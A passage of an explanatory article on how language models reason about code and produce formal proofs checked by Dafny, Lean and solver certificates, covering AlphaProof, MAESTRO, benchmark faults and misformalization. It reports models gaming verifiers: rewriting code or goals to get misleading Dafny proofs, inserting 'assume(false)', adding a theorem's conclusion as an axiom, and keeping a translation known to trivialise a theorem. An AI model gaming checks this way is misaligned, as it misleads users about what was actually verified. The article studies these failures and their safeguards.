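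*LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025) gave models altered programs like these and asked for the final values of the variables. On human-written programs, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model using chain of thought got 89 per cent of the values right under the standard rules, 78 per cent with unfamiliar symbols, and 39 per cent with swapped meanings.

If the model had been unable to apply rules from a prompt, it should also have failed with the unfamiliar symbols. It applied the rules fairly well when a symbol had no other meaning, but it had trouble setting aside the usual meaning of a plus sign. Qwen2.5 dates from 2024 and is not a reasoning model, so newer models may do much better. Even so, the experiment separates following the stated rules from remembering how such code normally behaves, which ordinary tracing tests mix together.

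### Training on execution traces

Programs in a training set show what code looks like, but they rarely include a record of what happens when the code runs. *CWM* (2025) describes the Code World Model, a model with 32 billion weights that Meta's FAIR CodeGen team trained on such records. The team ran Python functions and saved the local variables after each line, producing over 120 million traced functions. The model then learned to continue a trace. For the summing loop, the training text would alternate between a line of code, such as `s = s + i`, and the values after it, such as i = 2 and s = 3. This is still next-token prediction, but the correct next token now depends on how Python runs the code.

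To measure the effect, the team trained smaller models with and without the traces. Traces raised the score for predicting outputs on CRUXEval from 44.6 to 73.9 per cent, and the score for predicting inputs from 45.8 to 51.5 per cent. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the score barely changed, from 18.6 to 18.4 per cent. Poor prediction of what each line does was apparently not what limited these models at repairing software. Adding recorded sessions of agents working in software projects raised the score to 22.1 per cent.

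The full-sized model predicted about 88 per cent of CRUXEval's outputs correctly when it wrote out the trace, and 94 per cent when it reasoned in ordinary language, which took more than twice as many tokens. About 97 per cent of the intermediate states in its traces were exactly right, so its rules for Python are still slightly unreliable even after training on more than a hundred million examples.

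Training on symbolic execution has had similar results. In *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026), a model that could reason before answering was trained on traces that lead to bugs, then tested on whether it could recognise that a program violates a stated property. It caught 92 per cent of the violations in programs of up to 25 lines and 57 per cent in programs of 101 to 200 lines, compared with 81 and 30 per cent without this training. The training helped at every length, but the model still caught a smaller share of violations in longer programs.

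### Predicting whether a program stops

No finite set of execution traces can show that a program runs forever or that it stops on every input, so a model that predicts termination has to generalise beyond individual runs. Meta's team tested the Code World Model on predicting termination for 230 small Python programs, half of which never stop on some inputs. It scored 94 per cent with reasoning, but so did Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose model of the same size. Training on execution traces seems to have given the Code World Model no particular advantage on this task.

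Sultan and colleagues used a harder test, the 2,328 C programs in the termination category of the 2025 International Competition on Software Verification. The competition deducts 32 points for wrongly claiming that a program stops and none for answering "unknown", so they sampled ten answers from each model and recorded "unknown" unless all the answers that gave a verdict agreed. With this method, GPT-5 would have come second, behind a specialised tool called PROTON, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 third.

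For a program that never stops, the competition also asks for a witness, a description of a cycle the program can repeat forever. For example, without the line `i = i + 1`, the summing loop for n = 3 would return to i = 0 and s = 0 on every pass, and a description of that cycle would be a witness. A separate tool checks the witness. GPT-5's witnesses were always correctly formatted, but only 41 per cent of its correct claims of non-termination came with a valid one.

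The verdict may rest on good reasons that the model could not express in the required form, or it may be a good guess. A user who sees only the verdict cannot tell which. The test also gives full marks for correctly saying that a program always stops, even without a proof, so the high scores are mostly evidence of good prediction.

### Structured reasoning that nobody checks

A user can require a model to give evidence for its prediction. *Agentic Code Reasoning* (Ugare and Chandra, 2026) tested whether agents, which are models that can search a project's files over many steps, could tell if two proposed changes to a program would give the same test results. The agents could read the project but not run it.

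Two changes to the web framework Django were both meant to print the last two digits of a year. One called `format(year, "04d")` and kept the last two characters, and the other took the remainder on division by 100. An agent reasoning freely judged them equivalent, because they would be with Python's built-in `format` function. But the file defines its own `format` function, which expects a date, so the first change crashes.

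Ugare and Chandra gave agents a template that requires them to state what each change does, trace each relevant test under both changes, give a counterexample if the results differ, and then draw a conclusion. In the Django case, this led the agent to look up `format` and find the problem. On 170 deliberately difficult pairs, the template raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 78 to 89 per cent, though the agent took nearly three times as many steps. On 200 ordinary cases, where the agent compared a model's bug fix with a known correct one, accuracy was 93 per cent with the template and 87 per cent without it.

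The template does not help every model on every task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained almost nothing from it on a set of general questions about code. The template can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In one case, an agent carefully traced five functions and reported a problem that later code handled.

No simple program can check the completed template, so it is not a certificate in the usual sense, though Ugare and Chandra call it one. The agent writes "this test will pass" in ordinary language, and the claim can be false. The remaining errors often occurred because the agent assumed what a function does instead of following the code, even though the template's instructions prohibited this. The verdict also covers only the project's tests, and two changes that give the same result on every test can still behave differently on other inputs.

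*Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (Ugare and Chandra, 2025) describes a method for checking an agent's reasoning about code after it answers. The method translates the answer into facts in the logic language Datalog and tests the reasoning steps against an automatic analysis of the code. It has exposed wrong claims that two programs were equivalent.

### Proofs about a translation of the program

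Lahiri's neuro-formal verification, meant for languages such as Python that have no established verifier, produces proofs that software checks. An agent translates the program, its specification and the relevant library functions into Dafny, then searches for invariants and lemmas until Dafny accepts the proof. Dafny's guarantee applies only to the translated program. Nothing proves that the translation behaves like the original, so the method as a whole is not sound, and Lahiri measures its accuracy by experiment.

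An agent that wants a proof to succeed can get one by changing the problem. The method therefore works in stages:

1. The agent describes the library functions in Dafny and works out the precondition from the documentation, before it sees the specification.
2. It translates the program, quoting the Python line behind each translated line. It learns only about syntax and type errors at this stage, not about whether the proof would succeed.
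3. It translates the specification.
4. It searches for a proof, while software checks that none of the earlier parts has changed.

The method can also prove that a program is wrong. The agent proposes an input, and Dafny has to prove that the program violates the specification on that input. For the summing loop without its precondition, the agent could propose n = −2, and Dafny would prove that 0 is not equal to 1.

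Lahiri tested this with GPT-5.6 Sol on 103 correct Python programs and 103 buggy ones. He compared the staged method with asking the model directly for a verdict and with letting an agent use Dafny without the stages.

| Method | Right verdicts | Wrong verdicts | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's opinion alone | 148 | 58 | 0 |
| Staged proofs and refutations | 118 | 10 | 78 |

The model alone gave more right answers, but more than a quarter of its verdicts were wrong, and it gave users nothing to check. It rejected 56 of the 103 correct programs. With the staged method, 92 per cent of the verdicts were right, and each came with a proof that a user can inspect along with its assumptions.

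Eleven verdicts across the separate proof and refutation tests conflicted with the labels, and preconditions were involved in ten of them. One program converts a number to binary, and the method "refuted" it with −3 because the documentation never says that the number must not be negative. The same problem exists for `sum_to_n`, a function in the test set whose specification is n(n + 1)/2 with no condition on n. In the remaining case, a buggy program returned the largest item in a list plus 1. When the agent had to define Python's `max` function in Dafny, it copied the program's faulty loop, so the specification had the same bug and the proof succeeded.

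Without the stages, the agent obtained proofs for 98 per cent of the correct programs and 98 per cent of the buggy ones. Dafny checked the proofs correctly, but in 57 per cent of the misleading ones the agent had rewritten the code, in 35 per cent it had restated the goal using its own functions, and in the rest it had assumed something it should have proved. Such proofs are therefore no better than chance at showing whether the original program is correct. The stages prevent most of these misleading proofs with GPT-5.6 Sol, but they depend on the model translating faithfully. When Lahiri substituted the smaller GPT-5 mini, the staged method still proved 38 claims about programs that were wrong.

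## Letting a model search and a checker decide

When Dafny could not verify a proof in Lahiri's experiments, the agent revised the proof and tried again. Most systems that write formal proofs now work this way. A language model proposes proofs, and a proof assistant, usually Lean, accepts or rejects them.

### One cycle, from statement to accepted proof

The cycle starts with a formal statement, which the model may not change. Bayazıt, Li and Si (2025), in *A Case Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs in Verification with Proof Assistants*, use a textbook example in Rocq, the theorem that n + 0 = n for every natural number n. A plausible first draft of a proof is:

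```
Theorem add_0_r : forall n:nat, n + 0 = n.
Proof. intros n. reflexivity. Qed.
```

The tactic `intros n` takes an arbitrary n, and `reflexivity` proves an equation if both sides compute to the same thing. Here it fails, and Rocq reports that it cannot match n with n + 0. Rocq defines addition by recursion on the first number, so it can compute 0 + n but not n + 0 when n is unknown.

The software that runs the model adds this error message to the model's text, and the model writes its next draft by predicting the tokens that follow. Since computation alone was not enough, it might try induction:

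```
Theorem add_0_r : forall n:nat, n + 0 = n.
Proof.
  induction n as [ | n' IHn'].
  - reflexivity.
  - simpl. rewrite -> IHn'. reflexivity.
Qed.
```

Induction replaces the theorem with two goals. The first is 0 + 0 = 0, which Rocq can prove by computation. The second is S n' + 0 = S n', where S n' is the number after n', and the proof may assume that n' + 0 = n'. The tactic `simpl` turns the left side into S (n' + 0), and `rewrite` uses the assumption to replace n' + 0 with n', which makes both sides the same. At `Qed`, Rocq's kernel checks the term the tactics built and accepts the theorem. If the model had left out `rewrite`, Rocq would have rejected the last step and shown that S (n' + 0) = S n' still needed a proof.

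This kind of feedback helps with a weakness of early language models. Bayazıt and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-3.5's attempts at 579 theorems from Verdi, a Rocq project on distributed systems, produced 520 errors. The model often used induction when appropriate but then failed to find the right tactics for each goal. Newer systems use error messages to limit what they rewrite. According to Yao, one such system, APOLLO, uses Lean's messages to find the failing part of a proof and repairs only that part.

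### Splitting a theorem into lemmas

For a long proof, a model can first write a sketch that derives the theorem from several lemmas, with `sorry` in place of each lemma's proof. Lean can check that the theorem follows from the lemmas before anyone has proved them. The system then tries to prove each lemma separately and splits any that are still too hard into smaller lemmas.

Checking the lemmas separately saves work for the same reason that checking each guess in a series does. If each attempt at a lemma has a one-in-ten chance of success, the system needs about a hundred attempts to prove ten lemmas, instead of the about ten billion it would need if all ten had to be proved in the same attempt.

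The calculation assumes that the lemmas are true and easier than the theorem. But a model may propose a false lemma, which no number of attempts will prove, or several easy lemmas and one as hard as the original theorem.

### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) introduced AlphaProof, which combines a language model with AlphaZero, the algorithm that had learned to play chess, shogi and Go. The company published the method in *Nature* in November 2025. In *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), Chen and Jiang explain how AlphaProof treats a proof as a game against Lean.

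A position in the game lists the remaining goals and the assumptions available for each. A move is a tactic, which the model writes as text. Lean executes the tactic and returns either a new position or an error. Each move loses one point, so shorter proofs score higher. If a move splits a goal into two, only the longer of the two resulting proofs counts. For example, if one goal needs three more tactics and the other needs five, the total is −6, with −1 for the split and −5 for the longer branch.

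The same neural network suggests tactics and estimates the score that AlphaProof can still achieve from a position. AlphaProof uses both in a tree search, repeating these steps:

1. Starting from the theorem, it follows a path through positions it has already reached, favouring moves that have promising estimates or that it has rarely tried.
2. At the end of the path, the network suggests several tactics and Lean executes them. Those that work lead to new positions.
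3. The network estimates the score from each new position, and AlphaProof uses the estimate to update its averages for the moves along the path.

When a goal splits, AlphaProof works first on the part that looks harder, because the longer branch determines the score.

The network was first trained on code and mathematical text with ordinary language modelling, then learned to imitate human proofs in Lean. Next, it practised on about 80 million formal statements, which a version of Google's Gemini had produced from about a million problems in ordinary language. Mistranslated problems were still useful, since AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove the formal statement as written. Training focused on problems that the system had not solved or had solved only sometimes. Each proof that Lean accepted became training data for the network.

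People translated the problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof solved three of the six, including one that only five contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, and neither solved the two combinatorics problems. Their combined score of 28 out of 42 was one point short of a gold medal. One solution took minutes, but others took up to three days, while contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours. As it worked, AlphaProof generated variations of the contest problems and updated its weights by training on its proofs of them.

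### Provers since AlphaProof

Later provers have solved almost all the problems on several older tests. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) lists scores on miniF2F, a set of competition and course problems, that rise from 29.2 per cent in September 2021 to 99.6 per cent in July 2025. The systems had very different computing budgets, so the list is not a ranking. On the 2025 Putnam, a 12-problem competition for undergraduates, Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 problems, and AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent each solved all 12, according to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026).

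Many newer systems use general-purpose models with access to Lean and other tools, instead of a network trained only to suggest tactics. *MAESTRO* (Li, Shui and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the strongest, which runs several agents in parallel on the unproved lemmas of a shared Lean project. An agent that fails has to report what it tried, what fact it was missing, and whether it suspects that the lemma is false, with a counterexample checked in Lean if it has one. A coordinator agent reads all the reports and can change the overall plan. If two branches need the same fact, it can add it once for both. If a lemma turns out to be false, it can remove the lemma and everything built on it, while keeping any proved results that are still useful. Li and colleagues argue that earlier systems often kept splitting lemmas within a plan that could not work.

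The table gives their own results. MAESTRO also solved all six problems from the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad.

| Test | MAESTRO | Best result compared |
|---|---|---|
| PutnamBench, undergraduate competition problems | 669 of 672 | 597 (Goedel-Architect) |
| Lean-IMO-Bench, olympiad-style problems | 59 of 60 | 42 (LEAP) |
| AlgoVeri, verified programs | 76 of 77 | 65 (IDS) |
| arXivLean, June 2026, research theorems | 34 of 48 | 25 (ordinary coding agent) |

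Some of the gain may come from better underlying models. When both used Claude Opus 5, MAESTRO proved 34 of the arXivLean theorems and an ordinary coding agent proved 19. This comparison still does not isolate the effect of coordination, because systems with many agents can use more computing power. Jiang and colleagues recommend comparing such systems at equal budgets.

AlphaProof's successor, AlphaProof Nexus, edits only marked regions of a Lean file. Some regions contain the proof, and others contain values the system has to determine, such as whether a conjecture is true or false. *A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) compares three systems, including AlphaProof Nexus and one called h1, on six problems from the list left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. All three solved five of the problems. On the sixth, every attempt by h1 ran into Lean's time limits.

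A system can also find an argument first and formalise it later. In September 2026, OpenAI released a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. By its account, about 10,000 agents working in parallel wrote some 130 billion tokens in 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to formalise and verify the result in Lean.

### Why an unreliable model can give reliable proofs

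Suppose one draft in 1,000 is correct, and a grader accepts every correct draft and 1 per cent of the wrong ones. Of 100,000 drafts, 100 are correct and 99,900 are wrong. The grader accepts all 100 correct drafts and 999 wrong ones, so an accepted draft has only about a 9 per cent chance of being correct. In general, if p is the proportion of drafts that are correct and f is the proportion of wrong drafts that the grader accepts, then

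```
P(correct | accepted) = p / (p + (1 − p) × f)
```

With f at 1 per cent, the result depends heavily on how often the model is right:

| Correct drafts | Chance that an accepted draft is correct |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 92% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% |

The same grader is therefore useful on easy problems and nearly worthless on very hard ones. Adding a second grader with the same error rate would raise the 9 per cent to 91 if the two graders' mistakes were independent. But two copies of a model are likely to miss the same errors, and models checking proofs often have measured error rates well above 1 per cent.

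A sound checker never accepts a wrong draft (f = 0), so every accepted draft is correct, whatever the value of p. If p, the chance that a draft is correct, is 1 in 1,000, the system needs about 1,000 drafts on average to find a correct one. At 1 in 10,000, it needs about 10,000. A less reliable model therefore takes more computation or fails to find a proof.

This is why researchers can let a prover make thousands of attempts at each problem. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 88.9 per cent of miniF2F with up to 8,192 attempts per problem, and a problem counted as solved if Lean accepted any of them. If each attempt independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being correct, the chance of at least one correct proof in 8,192 attempts would be more than 99.9 per cent. Without a checker, somebody would have to find the correct proof among thousands of wrong ones.

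*Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers* (Le Duc and Liberti, 2025) describes a system that uses both kinds of check. One instance of GPT-5 writes a proof in ordinary mathematical language, and another looks for errors and sends it back for revision. Once the second instance accepts the proof, the first translates it into Lean. A person then compares the formal assumptions and conclusion with the original theorem, and Lean checks the proof. The two instances produced proofs for five of the six 2025 olympiad problems and for nearly a third of 66 open conjectures in number theory. However, Le Duc and Liberti warn at the start of the paper that readers should not yet take any of these proofs as correct, because the formalisation and human checking were unfinished.

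Le Duc and Liberti also show that their full procedure would certify only the formal proof. The model might make a mistake in the prose proof but happen to prove the theorem with a valid Lean proof that takes a different route.

### Training against a grader or a checker

The calculation treats f as fixed, but reward hacking tends to raise it when a model trains against a fallible grader. If training raises p from 0.1 to 1 per cent and f from 1 to 20 per cent, the model is right ten times as often, but the chance that an accepted draft is correct falls from about 9 to 5 per cent. The grader now accepts about 21 per cent of all drafts instead of 1.1 per cent, so anyone who looked only at the acceptance rate would see a large improvement.

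A sound checker does not have this problem, provided the model cannot change the statement being checked. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) cites a model that learned to get programs past a verifier by adding the line `assume(false)`. Like the misleading Dafny proofs in Lahiri's experiments, the result was formally valid but useless. Developers therefore have to prevent the model from changing the statement or adding assumptions, as well as check the proof. A model may also find a fault in the checking software.

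Rewards from a checker can also be too rare for the model to learn much from them. If only a complete proof earns a reward and one draft in 1,000 is correct, eight attempts at a problem will all fail more than 99 per cent of the time. AlphaProof's training favoured problems that it could sometimes solve, which makes rewards more frequent. Other developers have Lean mark which tactics in a failed proof were valid and where the first failure occurred, so that the model gets credit for a good start.

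Højer's point that training rewards a match with the statistics of the data is a fair description of pretraining. But in AlphaProof's later training, a tactic became more likely because it had led to proofs that Lean accepted, whether or not people usually write it. Chen and Jiang report that AlphaProof needed fewer search steps as training went on, so the network had apparently learned something about which steps lead to valid proofs. Its next tactic could still be invalid, so Lean executed every one.

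### One reasoner or two

The model and the checker can reasonably be regarded as two separate reasoners. Li and colleagues ran MAESTRO with four models, and the rules for accepting a proof stayed the same. Jiang and colleagues also argue that systems that plan, call tools and repair their own proofs rely on the same trusted base as the proof assistant, however elaborate they become. Donaldson calls the combination "a marriage made in heaven" because conventional software can check what the models write.

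But the search is hard to divide in this way. Lean's output determines which positions AlphaProof can explore. Because AlphaProof trains on variations of a problem, the results of Lean's checks can also change the network's weights before it finds a proof. AlphaProof could not search without Lean, and Lean's kernel would never have proposed the proof. Proof assistants also do some searching themselves, so the division between finding and checking exists within them as well as between them and the model. For example, Isabelle's Sledgehammer tool selects relevant facts, calls external provers, and tries to rebuild their proofs in Isabelle.

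Treating the model and checker as one reasoner makes sense when asking which theorems they can discover, because that depends on how well they work together. But the grounds for believing a theorem depend only on the checker and what it relies on. Even a series of model errors may happen to produce a valid formal proof. Le Duc and Liberti compare this to a mathematician's flash of inspiration.

### Certificates from untrusted solvers

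The same arrangement works for other hard computations. A solver that says a formula has a solution can give the solution, which anyone can check by substituting the values. If it says that there is no solution, the user has nothing to inspect unless the solver also provides a certificate. Philipp gives a small example with four conditions on x and y, each of which is true or false:

```
1.  x or y
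2.  x or not y
3.  not x or y
4.  not x or not y
5.  x                 from 1, 2
6.  contradiction     from 5, 3, 4
```

The last two lines are the certificate. For line 5, suppose x is false. Line 1 then requires y to be true, but line 2 requires it to be false, so x must be true. With x true, line 3 requires y to be true and line 4 requires it to be false, which gives line 6. The solver may have searched for a long time to find these steps, but the checker only has to follow the line numbers.

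Certificates are especially useful in security, where "no solution" may mean that an attack is impossible. Philipp had AI agents write checkers for several kinds of certificate, including those for SMT solvers such as Z3. For each kind, the agents first wrote a specification in Isabelle and proved that a checker meeting it would never accept a false claim. Isabelle generated a checker from this work, and for most kinds, other agents then wrote a faster one in Rust and verified it with Verus. People reviewed the specifications but none of the code or proofs.

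Verus relies on Z3, so a bug in Z3 could have compromised the verification of the Rust checkers. To guard against this, Philipp had Z3 produce a certificate for each of its answers about them. The system certified 3,726 Z3 answers from 20 Rust packages in total. Two checkers also accepted 15,662 proofs from answer-set programming, a method for stating and solving search problems in logic. The project found that five solvers, including Z3, could wrongly report that a problem had no solution.

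Philipp also tested the system with deliberate faults. In one test, swapping two commands made a checker print "verified" for every certificate it had rejected. Verus still accepted the altered program because the program's specification did not cover the printed message. Philipp then extended the specification to cover the choice of verdict, but the few lines that print it are still trusted without proof.

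Users also have to trust Isabelle's kernel, the compilers, part of Verus, the programs that read the input files, and the people who reviewed the specifications. The system prevents agents from editing a specification after this review, so agents can't weaken it to make their task easier. But they also can't correct a mistake that the reviewers missed.

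## Whether the formal statement says what was meant

If reviewers miss a mistake in a specification, the proof can still be valid and the checker can still work correctly, but the theorem isn't the one people wanted. A formal statement that doesn't match its source is called a misformalization. Models now translate whole papers into Lean, which creates many more statements where such mistakes can occur.

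### Why no checker can settle the question

Lean's kernel checks whether the proof establishes the formal statement, but it cannot check whether that statement matches what the user had in mind. The user could write a second formal statement and use Lean to prove the two equivalent, but someone would still have to judge whether the second matches the intention. *ProofStudio* (Nagashima, 2026) distinguishes verification, which establishes that a statement follows from its assumptions, from validation, which checks whether the statement captures what people require.

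Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, make the stronger claim that no algorithm can faithfully translate every mathematical text, even given a solution to the halting problem. A faithful translation has to resolve the ambiguities in the prose, and one reason no algorithm can always do this is that whether an expression is well defined can depend on an unsolvable computational problem. Like Church's theorem, this result concerns all possible inputs, so it does not rule out a person or model translating a particular paper correctly.

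### A vacuous theorem

The sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, … repeats every two terms, so its least period is 2. One might define the least period of a sequence w as the number N such that w(i + N) = w(i) for every i, with no smaller number having this property. The following Lean theorem uses that definition, and claims that every least period is 17:

```
theorem least_period (w : Nat → Nat) (N : Nat) (hN : 0 < N)
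    (hper : ∀ i, w (i + N) = w i)
    (hmin : ∀ M, M < N → ¬ (∀ i, w (i + M) = w i)) :
    N = 17 := (hmin 0 hN (fun _ => rfl)).elim
```

The proof is valid and needs no `sorry` or added axiom. The hypothesis `hmin` is that no M below N is a period. But M can be 0, which is a period of every sequence because w(i + 0) = w(i). The hypotheses therefore contradict each other, so any conclusion follows from them. The theorem is vacuous, meaning that nothing satisfies its hypotheses.

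Adding the condition 0 < M to `hmin` repairs the definition. The sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, … with N = 2 then satisfies all the hypotheses, and the theorem is false, as it should be. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports a contradictory minimality condition of this kind in an earlier version of CombiBench, a set of 100 combinatorics problems.

A missing hypothesis can also be harmless. One exercise in the ProofNet benchmark concerns a linear map T on a vector space V. It asks for a subspace that T maps onto the whole range of T and that contains no nonzero vector T sends to zero. The textbook assumes that V is finite-dimensional, but the Lean version does not. The axiom of choice gives such a subspace in infinite dimensions too, so dropping the assumption only makes the theorem more general, although Ammanamanchi and colleagues call the assumption essential.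 Deciding whether an omission matters can take as much mathematics as solving the exercise.

### Faults in benchmark statements

Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited five collections of Lean problems that developers use to compare provers: miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench. Many of the faults they found come from Lean's conventions for arithmetic. Division by zero gives 0, and so does 2 − 3 in the natural numbers. A statement that looks right on paper can therefore mean something else in Lean.

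Their software looks for risky patterns, such as a division, and tries to prove that each one is safe, for example because the denominator is never zero. If it can't, it reports a finding. It reported 4,833 findings across 13 versions of the five benchmarks, which contain 10,318 problems in total. Most are only warnings, but for 398 of them the software could certify a fault, such as a counterexample to the statement or a contradiction in its hypotheses.

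These numbers do not give an error rate, because several versions contain the same problems and one problem can trigger several warnings. The certified faults are unevenly spread. ProverBench accounts for 208 of them, and one check there, for statements that rely on axioms or `sorry`, produced 199 findings.

Software of this kind misses some faults, and some problems are wrong before anyone formalises them. A ProverBench problem states that the whole-number solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy satisfy x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u is y − 2x. This swaps x and u by mistake. The Lean version keeps this error and adds another. It omits the definition of u, so the formula would have to hold for every u and n. With x = 0, y = 1, u = 0 and n = 1, the formula gives 0 = 2 + √3.

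Such faults can lower a prover's score or raise it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues took 20 problems with certified faults, all unprovable as written, and corrected them by hand. Two provers had solved none of the originals. After the corrections, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two. In ProofNet, some statements were weaker than the exercises they came from and so were easier to prove, and repairing them lowered the provers' scores.

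The two effects can partly cancel, so a plausible total does not show that the individual problems are sound. The audit includes seven versions of miniF2F, and papers often do not specify which one they used, which also makes their results harder to compare.

### Whether models exploit the gap

A model that writes both the statement and the proof could make its task easier by changing the statement. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 for this behaviour on 303 logic problems. Each problem gives premises and a conclusion in English. The model has to write the premises as Lean axioms and the conclusion as a theorem, then prove the theorem or its negation. If it can do neither, it should say so. The model has many ways to cheat because no library fixes what the English words mean.

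Kim and colleagues count a translation as gaming if its errors allow a proof that a faithful translation would not. This definition does not depend on intent.

In the first set of tests, which the researchers call unified generation, the model wrote the axioms, theorem and proof together. Sometimes it could choose which answer to prove, and sometimes the prompt assigned one. When the prompt assigned the answer, the researchers tested each problem in both directions, since a faithful translation of consistent premises can support at most one of the two answers. Some prompts also hinted that a literal translation might not be enough.

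They found no systematic gaming. When told to prove a particular answer, the models reported failure in 40 to 76 per cent of cases, depending on the test. Claude Opus 4.5 reviewed 124 wrong answers with valid proofs and judged the translation faithful in 95 of them. The hint may have had some effect, since translations were unfaithful for 35 per cent of the wrong answers with the hint and 16 per cent without it, but these are only 17 and 12 cases.

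The researchers then separated the two stages. The model first wrote the axioms and theorem, and a second call had to prove the theorem without changing them. GPT-5 still added axioms in 107 of 909 attempts, and in more than half of those that the researchers classified, the new axiom was the conclusion itself. This tended to happen after earlier proof attempts had failed. DeepSeek-R1 added an axiom only once, but it mistranslated premises in the first stage.

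One problem shows both behaviours. A premise gives the place where somebody won, and the conclusion is about the event held there, so the proof needs an unstated rule linking places and events. GPT-5 translated the premise correctly, could not prove the conclusion, and added the conclusion as an axiom, but still answered "uncertain". DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it were about the event. It wrote in its reasoning that this would make the theorem trivial, but kept the translation and answered "true".

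Software can compare the axioms before and after the proof stage and so catch what GPT-5 did. DeepSeek-R1's output is consistent from start to finish, so only a comparison with the English can expose the error. The model that served as judge sometimes missed such errors. In another problem, it missed that DeepSeek-R1 had turned "a design by Max" into a design that Max adores.

The absence of systematic gaming may not hold for agents that keep working until a verifier accepts their proof. Kim and colleagues allowed at most three revisions and gave the models a way to decline. Without the staged safeguards, the agent in Lahiri's experiments obtained misleading proofs for nearly all the buggy programs.

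### Prose proofs and their Lean versions

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, according to *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* (The Free Press Journal). The claimed results include a region in which the Riemann zeta function has no zeros and, according to *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* (International Business Times), a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in theoretical computer science.

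Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) cites the repository's figure of about 42 per cent for the share of main results with Lean proofs. One of these results is about a hyperbolic group, an object in geometric group theory, and *LeanReviewBench* (2026), a benchmark for reviewing Lean projects, cites a separate OpenAI note on the scope of its formalization. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. Seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, records the formalization status of 38 families but did not run Lean on any of them.

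Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. The company also revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that an internal audit found the problems, while Infobae's later article says outside experts found the error. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and worries mainly about those without Lean proofs.

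The results with Lean proofs also raise the question of whether the Lean proof supports the manuscript that people read. Bastounis and colleagues studied this for OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which has its own repository and is not one of the 722 manuscripts. They begin with a much simpler fact, that the polynomial p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof of this, based on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for a Lean version. At x = 0 this product is −1, although p(0) = 1. The model returned a Lean proof that used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so it passed Lean's check even though the written proof was wrong.

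Le Duc and Liberti warned that a valid Lean proof might use a different argument from a faulty prose proof. If the prose argument is wrong and the only goal is a proof that Lean accepts, the model can succeed only by finding a different argument.

Bastounis and colleagues found two clear mismatches between the Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean version. Lemma 8.6 bounds the derivatives of one function, up to some order m, by those of another function up to order m + 4. The closest Lean theorems are weaker because they need derivatives up to order m + 5. The second mismatch is in a bound on the effect of pressure, where the Lean version contains an extra quantity and has a substantially different proof.

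Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. The first mismatch gives little reason to think it is, because the paper and the Lean code add up different infinite series that both converge. The mismatches also do not cast doubt on the final theorem, if its formal statement is right. They matter to a mathematician who wants to use Lemma 8.6 in other work, because Lean has not checked the lemma as the paper states it.

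Translations of other papers have been fairly accurate. *Paper2Lean* (2026) describes a system of agents that formalised 20 research papers. Experts judged 473 of the 494 resulting items faithful to their sources. The other 21 amount to about one per paper. Even one error can be serious if it is in a definition, because it can change the meaning of every theorem that uses that definition.

Formal statements can also differ from their sources because people have added conditions on purpose. Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026), in *AI4SLT*, describe a library of about 30,000 lines on statistical learning theory, in which people planned the proofs and Claude wrote much of the Lean. They found that textbooks routinely leave conditions implicit. For example, the library's version of the Gaussian logarithmic Sobolev inequality requires g² log g² to have a finite integral. Their prose version does not mention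 this condition, but anyone who uses the Lean theorem must first prove that the condition holds.

### What a program's specification leaves out

A mathematical theorem usually has a prose statement to compare the formal one with, but often nobody has written down everything a program should do. The program lean-zip, which ten AI agents wrote and verified in Lean, compresses and decompresses files in the same formats as zlib, a widely used library. One of its main theorems states that, for any data of less than a gigabyte, decompressing the compressed data gives back the original. A program that never changed its input would also satisfy this theorem, but lean-zip has further proofs about the compression method.

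kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break the program by fuzzing, which means running it on huge numbers of generated inputs to look for crashes. The blogger removed the theorems and documentation, so that Claude would not know the code was verified, and let it run the tests. In about 105 million runs, it found no memory faults in the verified code, but it did find two faults elsewhere:

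- The part that reads ZIP archives trusts the file size written in the archive. A 156-byte file that claims to contain several exabytes makes the program run out of memory and crash. No theorem covered this part.
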